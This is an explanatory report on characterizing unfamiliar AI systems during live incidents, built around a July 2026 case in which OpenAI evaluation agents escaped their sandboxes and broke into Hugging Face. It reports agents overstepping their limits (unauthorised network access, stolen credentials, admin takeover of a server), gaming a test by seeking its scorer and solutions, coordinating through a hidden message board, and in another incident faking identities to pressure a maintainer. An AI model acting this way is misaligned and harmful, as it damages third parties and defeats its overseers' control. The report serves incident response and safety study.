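# Rapid characterization of an unfamiliar AI system during a live incident

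## What responders need to know about an unidentified AI system

Rapid characterization means estimating, within hours or days and while an incident is still under way, what an unfamiliar AI system is and how it behaves. Responders need to do this when a company finds an AI agent (software that uses an AI model to plan and act with little supervision) in its network and does not know who runs it. They also need to do it when someone leaks a model's files, an online service does not disclose which model it runs, or a developer's own agent does something nobody asked for.

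Responders need information about the system to decide whether to disconnect it, whom to warn, which provider to call and how widely to search for damage.

AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a draft playbook for the first four hours of an incident, warns that killing an agent's process destroys its context window (the text the model is working from), which is often the only record of why the agent acted. Stopping the process also may not end the incident, because the agent may have left scheduled tasks or new accounts behind. Who needs to be warned depends on what the system can reach, and some warnings have deadlines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have two days to report a serious incident affecting critical infrastructure.

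Responders need to identify the model to know which provider to contact, if any. If the model runs on a provider's servers, that provider can close the account and preserve its logs, which it may otherwise delete within 30 days. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files, the attacker may be running it privately, and no provider will have logs. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the company could not tell which of these cases it faced. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that much of the response can proceed without identifying the model, since the company still closed the flaws, revoked credentials and informed law enforcement.

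Responders who don't know what the AI system is will find it harder to decide how widely to search for damage. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) advises responders to ask what a compromised session could have reached, as well as what the attacker did. An agent that can find new software flaws may be able to reach far more than its permissions suggest. OpenAI's models turned out to be behind the Hugging Face intrusion, and a week after its first statement the company added that they had also used accounts on four other services (OpenAI, 2026).

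To make these decisions, responders need to know what the system is, what it can do, what it tends to do, and what it is pursuing. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Logs of a successful break-in show that the system can break in, regardless of who made the model. Responders who know the model's name can look up its published test results, but they will not know from the name what instructions someone gave it.

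### Model, harness and AI system

A model is a trained network, defined by its weights, the numbers set during training. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for much the same thing. An AI system is a model together with its harness, tools, permissions and safeguards.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between model and system ambiguous in many of them. The distinction can matter a good deal when assigning fault. In a Chinese case they describe, the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because components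 of the system had elicited the output.

The same model can behave very differently in two harnesses. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during hacking exercises. The baseline used the light, generic instructions that OpenAI gives research models under evaluation. With the harness and standing instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than one per cent of the baseline. These experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the results do not show which mattered more. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its products are safer than the research set-up that failed.

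Harnesses also affect a model's ability, since they determine how the model sees tools and errors and when the agent retries or stops. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 63 hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and 19 in the PI harness, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI.

Not every model is so sensitive to its harness. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four open-weight models in five harnesses on cases from a simulated bank. One model handled between 82.1% and 93.6% of cases correctly, depending on the harness, while another stayed between 87.8% and 89.7%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites benchmark results in which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

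Knowing which model a system uses narrows the range of plausible behaviour, sometimes considerably, but does not determine it. If responders test the same model in their own harness, they learn about the model directly but can only infer how the system in the incident behaves.

### Capability, propensity and goal

A capability is what a system can do when it tries and is well equipped. A propensity is how often a system behaves in a given way under given conditions. A goal is an outcome that a system pursues even as circumstances change, and observers can only infer it.

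An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how the three can differ. During a cyber security evaluation in July 2026, AISI assigned agents a security challenge, gave them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes these deliberately permissive conditions as part of its method. Cyber Daily, a security news outlet, quotes AISI's finding that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The worst of these involved an agent that submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), concludes that the agents in this and similar incidents seemed intent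 on their task and not on any broader aim.

If that reading is right, the goal was the same in all 122 runs, while the behaviour that caused alarm appeared in about 8% of them. That 8% is only a rough estimate of propensity under AISI's conditions, because the runs covered several models and one model accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. For capability, a single run is enough to show that a system can devise false identities, and the 112 runs without alarming behaviour are not evidence against it. It remains unknown whether the system could get malicious code past a careful maintainer, because that attempt failed.

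A system can also have an aim but lack the means to achieve it. IST describes an Anthropic evaluation in which a Claude model tried and failed to get money to buy a phone number for a registration. It then registered by another route.

Researchers measure capability and propensity differently. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability. In the standard psychometric model, a system of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability

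σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and a sets how sharply the probability rises. More ability never lowers it.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this curve does not suit propensities, since too much of a tendency can ruin a result as surely as too little. They place the system's propensity at a point θ on a scale and multiply two logistic curves:

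A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

Here b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. One item offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 option has the highest expected value, at $15. Reckless and overcautious systems both fail to choose it, even though they may be able to do the arithmetic.

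Goals are harder to establish, because the same actions usually fit more than one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive theoretical limits on how well behavioural data alone can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even assuming that an internal model of the world guides it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. But *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work that found goal-directedness in language models to be measurably distinct from performance and consistent across tasks. Responders need a hypothesis about the goal that predicts where the agent will go next, and they can use one without deciding whether the system has goals in any deeper sense.

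### What responders can get access to

How fully responders can answer the four questions depends on their access to the system. With trace-only access, they have only the records the system left and cannot query it. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internals. With weight access, they have the model's files and can run, inspect and fine-tune the model (train it further).

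| Situation | Usual access | What responders can study | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown agent in a victim's network | Trace-only | The whole system's actions in a real setting | Any way to repeat or vary those actions |
| Leaked weights | Weights | The model, under any test they choose | The original harness and records of use |
| Unlabelled online service | Black-box | The system's answers to chosen inputs | The internals, and assurance that the model stays the same |
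| Developer's own agent misbehaving | Weights, with harness and logs | Nearly everything | A settled account of propensities and goals |

A responder with more access to the model may still know less about the system. Someone who holds leaked weights can test the model at length without knowing what harness a malicious user will build for it. The victim of an intrusion cannot test anything but has logs of what the complete system did during the incident. AI Investigations warns that providers update models silently, so a test of an unlabelled service a week later may measure a different model from the one in the incident.

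The situations are defined by the responders' position, so one event can fall under two of them. In the July intrusion, Hugging Face was dealing with an unknown agent, while OpenAI was dealing with its own agents. Correctly guessing the provider can therefore help a victim, because the provider may have the logs, the harness and the weights.

### Why pre-release evaluation does not transfer directly

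Developers and outside testers already measure capabilities and propensities before a model's release. Their procedures assume a known model, the developer's cooperation and, often, weeks of work. Under the EU code of practice, the developer submits a report before release that covers the model's behaviour and includes external evaluations. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, took about a month in spring 2026 to test models that developers had shared with it, and the companies could redact claims before publication. This is a weak source because it is a machine-generated summary of METR's report. A victim that has only logs has no developer to ask, and its attacker may still be active.

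Evaluators often remove safeguards to find the most a model can do. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion measured maximum capability, not normal behaviour in production. A published score from such a test is useful to responders who have identified the model, but they cannot use it to estimate how often a system with its safeguards in place would misbehave. The score may also understate what the model can do, because an attacker could have found a better harness. In Li and colleagues' tests, the harness from GPT-6 Astra's own vendor never gave that model its highest score.

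### Triage

In the hours available, responders can usually manage only triage: a provisional sorting that guides action and that they revise later. AI Investigations offers one version, with five starting hypotheses:

- the system malfunctioned without pursuing any goal of its own
- someone misused or manipulated it, for instance by planting instructions in material it read
- it pursued an outcome that nobody had requested
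- its operator configured it badly
- the incident did not happen as reported.

The playbook tells responders to keep several hypotheses open and to write down what evidence would distinguish them. It is at version 0.1 and says it has not yet been tested in a real incident. Its hypotheses also concern the cause of the incident more than the nature of the system, so they cover only part of the four questions.

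Responders should claim little when they first label an unidentified system. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal, suggests that in the first six hours responders may have grounds to say only that something anomalous occurred. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents advises teams to state what they know, what they suspect and what they are doing about each. A label needs more certainty when the action based on it is harder to reverse. A team can restore a credential it revoked on suspicion, but it cannot recover the memory of a process it has killed, and it will struggle to take back a public accusation against the wrong provider.

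Even a well-informed early account of an AI system's goal can change. In July 2026, OpenAI described its models as having broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to a test. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drawing on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. A defender relying on the July account would have guarded the stored solutions and might have left the scoring code unmonitored.

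## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and how its models were identified

Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems on 13 July 2026. Over the next week, it analysed the attacker's logs and correctly worked out what kind of system it had faced, but it could not identify the models that had powered the agents. They were identified on 20 July, when OpenAI was investigating what looked like a separate problem and asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials.

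### Warnings inside OpenAI

The agents came from OpenAI's own tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran these tests in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep agents off the internet. Agents in the sandboxes could install software through an internal copy of Artifactory, a package server from the company JFrog. From May onwards, agents in OpenAI's training runs also used Artifactory to leave each other messages and then to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both uses around 26 May.

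OpenAI describes two further warnings in its technical report on the incident. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep (a scan for reachable services) inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Heavy agent traffic then brought Artifactory down late on 4 July, which set off an alert on 5 July. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the vulnerability to JFrog. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

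OpenAI acted on the second alert but treated it as a case of a compromised server. Its incident response leaders did not yet understand that agents had built a message board, or why that mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. They might also have shortened the search for the source of the intrusion. Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, some OpenAI staff knew that ExploitGym agents were moving through a network without authorisation. Anyone who knew this when they read Hugging Face's public statement would have had reason to check OpenAI's own agents first.

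### When the intrusion began and how long it lasted

Published accounts date the start of the intrusion anywhere from 7 to 11 July, mostly because they measure different things. The most precise record is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes that report's summary at length, and *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes the report's estimate of how long the agents spent inside the company's infrastructure. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a longer chronology, which Willison drew up from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

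| Period | What it covers | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 13 July | From the launch of the ExploitGym runs until the agents lost access to Hugging Face | METR |
| 8 to 13 July | From the agents' first contact with the public internet | OpenAI |
| 9 to 13 July, about four and a half days | All the attacker actions that Hugging Face could recover | Schneier |
| 11 to 13 July, about two and a half days | Activity inside Hugging Face's infrastructure | skybrian |
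| 8 to 19 July | Attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure | Willison |

Hugging Face has two figures of its own because the agent logs it recovered begin before the break-in. The agents worked from a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left unsecured on the internet. Hugging Face calls this sandbox an external launchpad, and it retrieved some of the agents' logs from there while fighting off the intrusion. The logged actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

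The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's table of events. The last recorded action came just under 58 hours later, which agrees with the estimate of two and a half days. The Saturday start also explains why Hugging Face first described the intruder as moving through its clusters "over a weekend".

The same distinction affects the best-known number in the case, the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. More than a quarter of the actions therefore came before the agents took anything from Hugging Face's servers.

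Two published dates look wrong. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* dates Hugging Face's containment of the intrusion to 16 July, the day the company disclosed it. METR's transcripts show agents losing their access on 13 July, and Hugging Face wrote on the 16th that it had responded "earlier this week". Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, dates the start of the attack to "Thursday 8th", but that Thursday was 9 July.

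### How Hugging Face analysed the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security signals, and that system detected the intrusion by connecting several of them. Tech Trenches, a commentator's newsletter, reports that the system then failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face's own list of repairs is consistent with this, since it includes a change that gets serious signals to a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

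The company then had more than 17,000 recorded events to read. It ran AI agents over the whole log to reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators of compromise (traces that reveal an attacker's presence), list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, but it gives no error rate for the results.

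The log was long and messy. SANS, a security training organisation, describes it as full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder. An analyst who mistook that code for real rootkits would have searched for malware that nobody had installed.

Hugging Face first tried to do this work with leading models through their providers' commercial services. It had to send these models large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attacker's control channel, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused "a large part of that work".

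It is hard to block attackers without also blocking investigators, because a request to explain an exploit contains the exploit and can look much like a request from someone who wants to use it. The provider also cannot easily check who is asking. More than one provider's filters caused this problem. METR, which later investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, ran into the same kind of filter on an OpenAI model. Although METR's investigators were working at OpenAI's offices, they could continue only once OpenAI gave them a version without the filter.

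Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so no outside provider could block the work and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company. Hugging Face later used open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, to decipher most of the payloads, which the agents had split into pieces and encrypted.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. SANS agrees, and adds that a procedure for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security work, but only after the two companies had made contact, when the first analysis was already done. Using open-weight models as a fallback depends on those models staying legal. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported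 on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

### What Hugging Face could say on 16 July

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The attacker had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, using a control channel that moved automatically between public services. The company concluded that the whole campaign had been run by an autonomous agent framework, which seemed to be built on a harness for security research. This was a good inference, since the agents were taking a security test.

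Hugging Face wrote that it did not know whether the attacker had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A jailbroken model is one whose user has found a way around its safeguards, and an open-weight model can be run without a provider. Both possibilities assume an outsider, so they leave out a developer running its own model with the safeguards turned down. The omission is understandable, because OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

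The agents' choice of target was another clue. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar benchmark. Ordinary thieves would have had little reason to limit themselves to those datasets. But this could at most have suggested that someone running such a benchmark was responsible, and many organisations test models for cyber abilities. Hugging Face's first statement mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets".

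Hugging Face was right not to claim more than its evidence supported. Schneier, a security researcher, suggests that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The effect could have been similar if Hugging Face had confidently but wrongly blamed a Chinese model.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. (Willison dates this contact to 16 July, but OpenAI's later written report gives the 17th.) Although OpenAI was responsible for the intrusion, neither company had yet connected it with OpenAI's tests.

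### How the companies made the connection

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs that afternoon. The activity was an attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure and played no part in the earlier break-in at Hugging Face, which responders had no reason yet to suspect.

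Their investigation led them to an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had been using the account to store files for their attacks. On 20 July responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion.

Hugging Face then supplied two more matches. In its investigation, it had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

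Of these three matches, the hostname is much harder to explain by coincidence than the other two, because it belonged to a server inside OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI writes that the shared credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. That caution is reasonable because agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where other intruders could have found them too, and OpenAI does not specify whether the two matching credentials were among them. The login for the Organization 1 account had also leaked publicly. Still, two unrelated attackers would be very unlikely to leave all three traces.

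None of this evidence concerns how the agents behaved or wrote, and investigators could have used the same evidence to link two intrusions by a human hacker. Interpreting it also required both companies, because Hugging Face had the hostname and the storage account while OpenAI had the agents' files. OpenAI does not specify when Hugging Face's responders first saw the hostname, or whether they could have recognised it as OpenAI's.

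Hugging Face's traffic contained a possible earlier clue. According to METR, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests on 10 July as coming from bots, because they arrived from an OpenAI server. That alone would have been weak evidence, since OpenAI was a legitimate customer. The agents later staged the attack through the Modal sandbox, so an investigator who traced the traffic would have reached the machine of an unsuspecting Modal customer.

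OpenAI went from its alert to the match in about a day, while Hugging Face had been working on the case for a week. This was largely because OpenAI could trace suspicious activity to a named test on its own systems, while Hugging Face could follow the evidence only as far as other people's infrastructure.

By 20 July, identifying the models could no longer help Hugging Face contain the intrusion, but it gave OpenAI a reason to act against the source. OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym and, by 23 July, had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down. Six days later it found and stopped one more version it had missed.

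### Which models ran the agents

The matches identified the organisation behind the agents. To identify the models, OpenAI had to consult its own records, and its public account of them changed over several weeks. On 21 July OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it corrected the second description, saying the model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. Forlini noted in late July that other models might also have taken part, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spoken of a combination of models, two of which the company had mentioned. The technical report of 26 August gave the number of models involved as two.

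METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though it could not rule out a small contribution from other models. The proportions depend on which agents one counts. OpenAI gave METR 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they joined the attack. Of these, 1,074 (about 90%) came from the internal model and 122 (about 10%) from Sol. METR relied on OpenAI for these records and could not question the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

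OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromises to the internal model, which it describes as similar in scale to Sol, with training that encouraged persistence and collaboration between agents. Sol's agents had a smaller role. One ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and others read small amounts of data from private or protected datasets.

Both of Hugging Face's early possibilities were therefore wrong. The internal model was not open-weight, and OpenAI had never offered it to customers, so no outside customer could have jailbroken it. Sol was a hosted model, but nobody had jailbroken the copies in the attack. OpenAI had run them without its usual classifiers, which block dangerous requests, and with other safeguards reduced.

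This outcome limits what Hugging Face could have learned by comparing the agents' text with the output of known models. For about 95% of the agents, no outsider could have included the correct model in a list of candidates, a difficulty known as the open-set problem. A match for the remaining 5% would have pointed to Sol. Hugging Face would probably have wrongly concluded that someone had jailbroken a hosted model, but it would still have called the right company, OpenAI.

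## Reading the records an AI agent leaves behind

Hugging Face could not learn from its logs which models it had faced, but the logs contained evidence of what the agents could do and what they were trying to achieve. Most intrusion victims also have trace-only access.

Responders first collect the logs, group related entries and sort them by time. They then separate what the agent achieved from what it only attempted, and consider what each sequence of actions implies about its abilities and aims. METR's investigation of the July agents is a useful guide because the team published its methods in detail. The team had far better records than a victim would have, but still had difficulty at each step.

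### From raw logs to a sequence of events

Responders who search for logs that match their suspicions may miss most of what happened. OpenAI first searched for signs of the intrusion and gave METR the roughly 285 transcripts it found, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. A later check suggested that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts.

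To test whether the larger set was complete, METR's team picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had posted each one. They found the exact action for 93 and traced six of the other seven to an agent. One miss in 100 is still compatible with about 5% of the messages coming from agents outside the set. A victim with two independent records, such as firewall logs and server logs, can run the same check by sampling events from one and looking for them in the other.

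The next step is to group the entries. The board held about 1.2 million of them, but more than a million were pieces of roughly 5,900 files that agents had split up to send. Only about 63,000 were messages. Names can mislead. METR's team at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a joint project, and later learned that it was an agent's name. Grouping by account can also fail, because agents may share one. According to OpenAI, many of its research workloads used the same Artifactory credential, so the credential alone could not distinguish one agent from another.

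METR's team also had to rebuild the timeline, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. They looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and assumed a steady pace in between. If action a happened at time t_a and action b at time t_b, the estimate for an action k between them is

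t_k = t_a + (t_b − t_a) · (k − a)/(b − a).

The team tested this by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours because the method does badly where known times are sparse. The test included few such stretches. An error of a few minutes does not matter when dating an escalation, but it can reverse the order of two messages and make the wrong agent appear to be giving instructions.

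### Signs that the actor is an AI agent

To judge whether an AI agent produced a set of records, responders should measure the delay between an unusual reply from a server and the next command that makes use of it. An AI agent can read an unexpected error and send a command that fits it within seconds, hour after hour. Human intruders also adapt to what they find, but they need time to read and type, while ordinary scanning scripts repeat fixed steps. Speed alone is a poor sign of an agent. On 11 July, the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents averaged about one recorded action every 11 seconds, and ordinary scanning scripts work much faster than that.

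Another sign is that many sessions change their method at almost the same time. Early on 11 July, one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and within hours the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. A criminal group with shared tools could produce a similar pattern, though probably not so quickly.

Agents also leave traces of their harness and their task. The July agents' messages mentioned their remaining budgets, their task numbers and the scorer, which a human thief would have no reason to mention. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a post on a public wiki in which an account called ResearchHelperY asked for exact Australian prescription statistics and the technical settings needed to retrieve them. Such traces can reveal what the intruder's task is as well as what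 type of actor it is. But an operator can fake them or remove them, so their absence is weak evidence that the intruder is human.

Defenders can also test a visitor with decoys. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable computer set up to attract attackers for study. Palisade planted instructions in the text it showed visitors, which a language model might follow but a conventional script would ignore. It then timed the replies to distinguish models from people, who respond more slowly. In about three months the honeypot recorded more than eight million attack attempts and flagged eight possible AI agents.

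When AI agents are this rare, even an accurate test will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one attempt in a million comes from an AI agent, and a test wrongly flags one ordinary attempt in 10,000. Among eight million attempts, the test would raise about 800 false alarms and find at most eight agents. If responders count only the attempts that a second test also flags, and that test has the same error rate and errs independently of the first, responders should expect less than one false alarm. This is a good reason to combine tests based on planted instructions with tests based on timing.

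A complex intrusion is much more likely to involve an AI agent than an attack on a honeypot is, so a positive result is more likely to be correct there. A negative result is weak evidence in either setting, because a capable agent may recognise a planted instruction and ignore it, and an operator can slow an agent down to a human pace.

### What successes and failures imply about ability

To tell whether an agent's request succeeded, responders need a record of the server's reply as well as the request. Majid and colleagues found archived requests for configuration files on a climate data website but no evidence that the site had returned any, so they could report only an attempt. Some actions fall between an attempt and a success. OpenAI describes an agent that confirmed that a flaw would let it run commands on a Hugging Face server but did not run any at that point.

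One success is enough to set a lower bound on capability, but only for the conditions in which it happened. In July the conditions included hundreds of agents sharing notes, tools and credentials. If each of 700 agents had only a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would find it is

1 − 0.99^700 ≈ 99.9%.

The agent that found the flaw could then share it with all the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The lower bound applies to the group, so responders should not assume that one copy of the model could do the same. They should also check what help the agent had. For example, an agent that gets in with a leaked password has shown that it can find and use leaked passwords, but not that it can break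 a login system.

An agent that failed at something in the records may still be able to do it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, 20 straight failures rule out only success rates above about 14%. Even this limit assumes that the attempts are independent and that nothing changes between them, but agents learn from failures and pass on what they learn. On 8 May an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded with the same general type of attack, partly by using information from the message board.

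Agents can also fail because they misunderstand their situation. Within hours of setting up the main board, the July agents had worked out how to get correct answers to their test tasks. They then spent days looking for something better because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI ran no such check, and according to METR, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the answers they had. An observer who judged the agents by those days of apparently fruitless effort would have badly underestimated their abilities.

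A drop in activity is just as hard to interpret. Hugging Face's count of attacker actions roughly halved on 12 July. METR found that a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, had stopped simultaneously at around 01:30 UTC, and it thinks an external process probably killed them. The drop was therefore poor evidence about the agents' ability, their interest in continuing, or Hugging Face's defences.

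### Dry runs as evidence about aims

Hugging Face observed that the agents made destructive calls to its cloud services as dry runs, which check whether a service would permit an operation, such as deleting a server, without carrying it out. This suggests that the agents meant no damage.

How much a piece of evidence counts depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. An agent looking for information would have good reason to use dry runs to check what its stolen credentials allowed, and no reason to delete anything. A saboteur preparing a single large strike would also want to check its permissions first. The dry runs are fairly probable under both hypotheses, so on their own they do little to show which is right. They are better evidence against recklessness, since an agent indifferent to damage would have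 had less reason to avoid the real call.

If the service replied that it would allow a deletion, and the agent then kept its access for hours without deleting anything, sabotage becomes much less likely. If the service refused, the agent may have done no damage only because it lacked permission.

METR's transcripts provide some direct evidence of restraint. One agent held a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running servers, and it decided against doing so because of the ethical risks, but it continued the intrusion using stolen credentials. One agent's reasoning cannot establish why several hundred others behaved as they did.

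### What METR and Redwood did

Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. They also received the message board on which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000.

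METR, Redwood and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part, and what OpenAI used them for
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether different copies of the models collaborated
- whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last of these, and METR answered that it did. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

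The team could not query the internal model behind most of the attack, so it had to infer motives from what the agents had already written. It used AI analysts to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
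| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two reasons overlap too much to tell from the counts alone which mattered more. An analyst who chose one main reason for each agent classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or transcripts. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it did not check the classifications in detail. OpenAI's original account, that the agents wanted the test's solutions, therefore had some basis but was incomplete.

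Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined hoping to find something interesting to share with the others. A responder who assumed that such a large operation must follow a coherent plan could easily have read too much into the choice of targets.

METR found strong evidence that agents knew the attack was outside their task. Their instructions limited them to one specified vulnerability, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR looked for agents that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test and found none, but it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts. If those transcripts were a random sample, finding none in 30 is compatible with up to about 10% of agents having reached that conclusion, and finding none in 10 with up to about 26%.

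Ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent declined to join the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the misbehaviour, but none that did so.

These findings depend on the agents' written reasoning reflecting why they acted. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend using such reasoning as evidence but caution that it does not always match the process behind a model's actions. In this case there is some reason to trust it. METR searched for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. The agents also admitted that they were out of scope, which is hard to explain as an attempt to look good.

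### How far to trust AI analysts

METR's team could not read all this material, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

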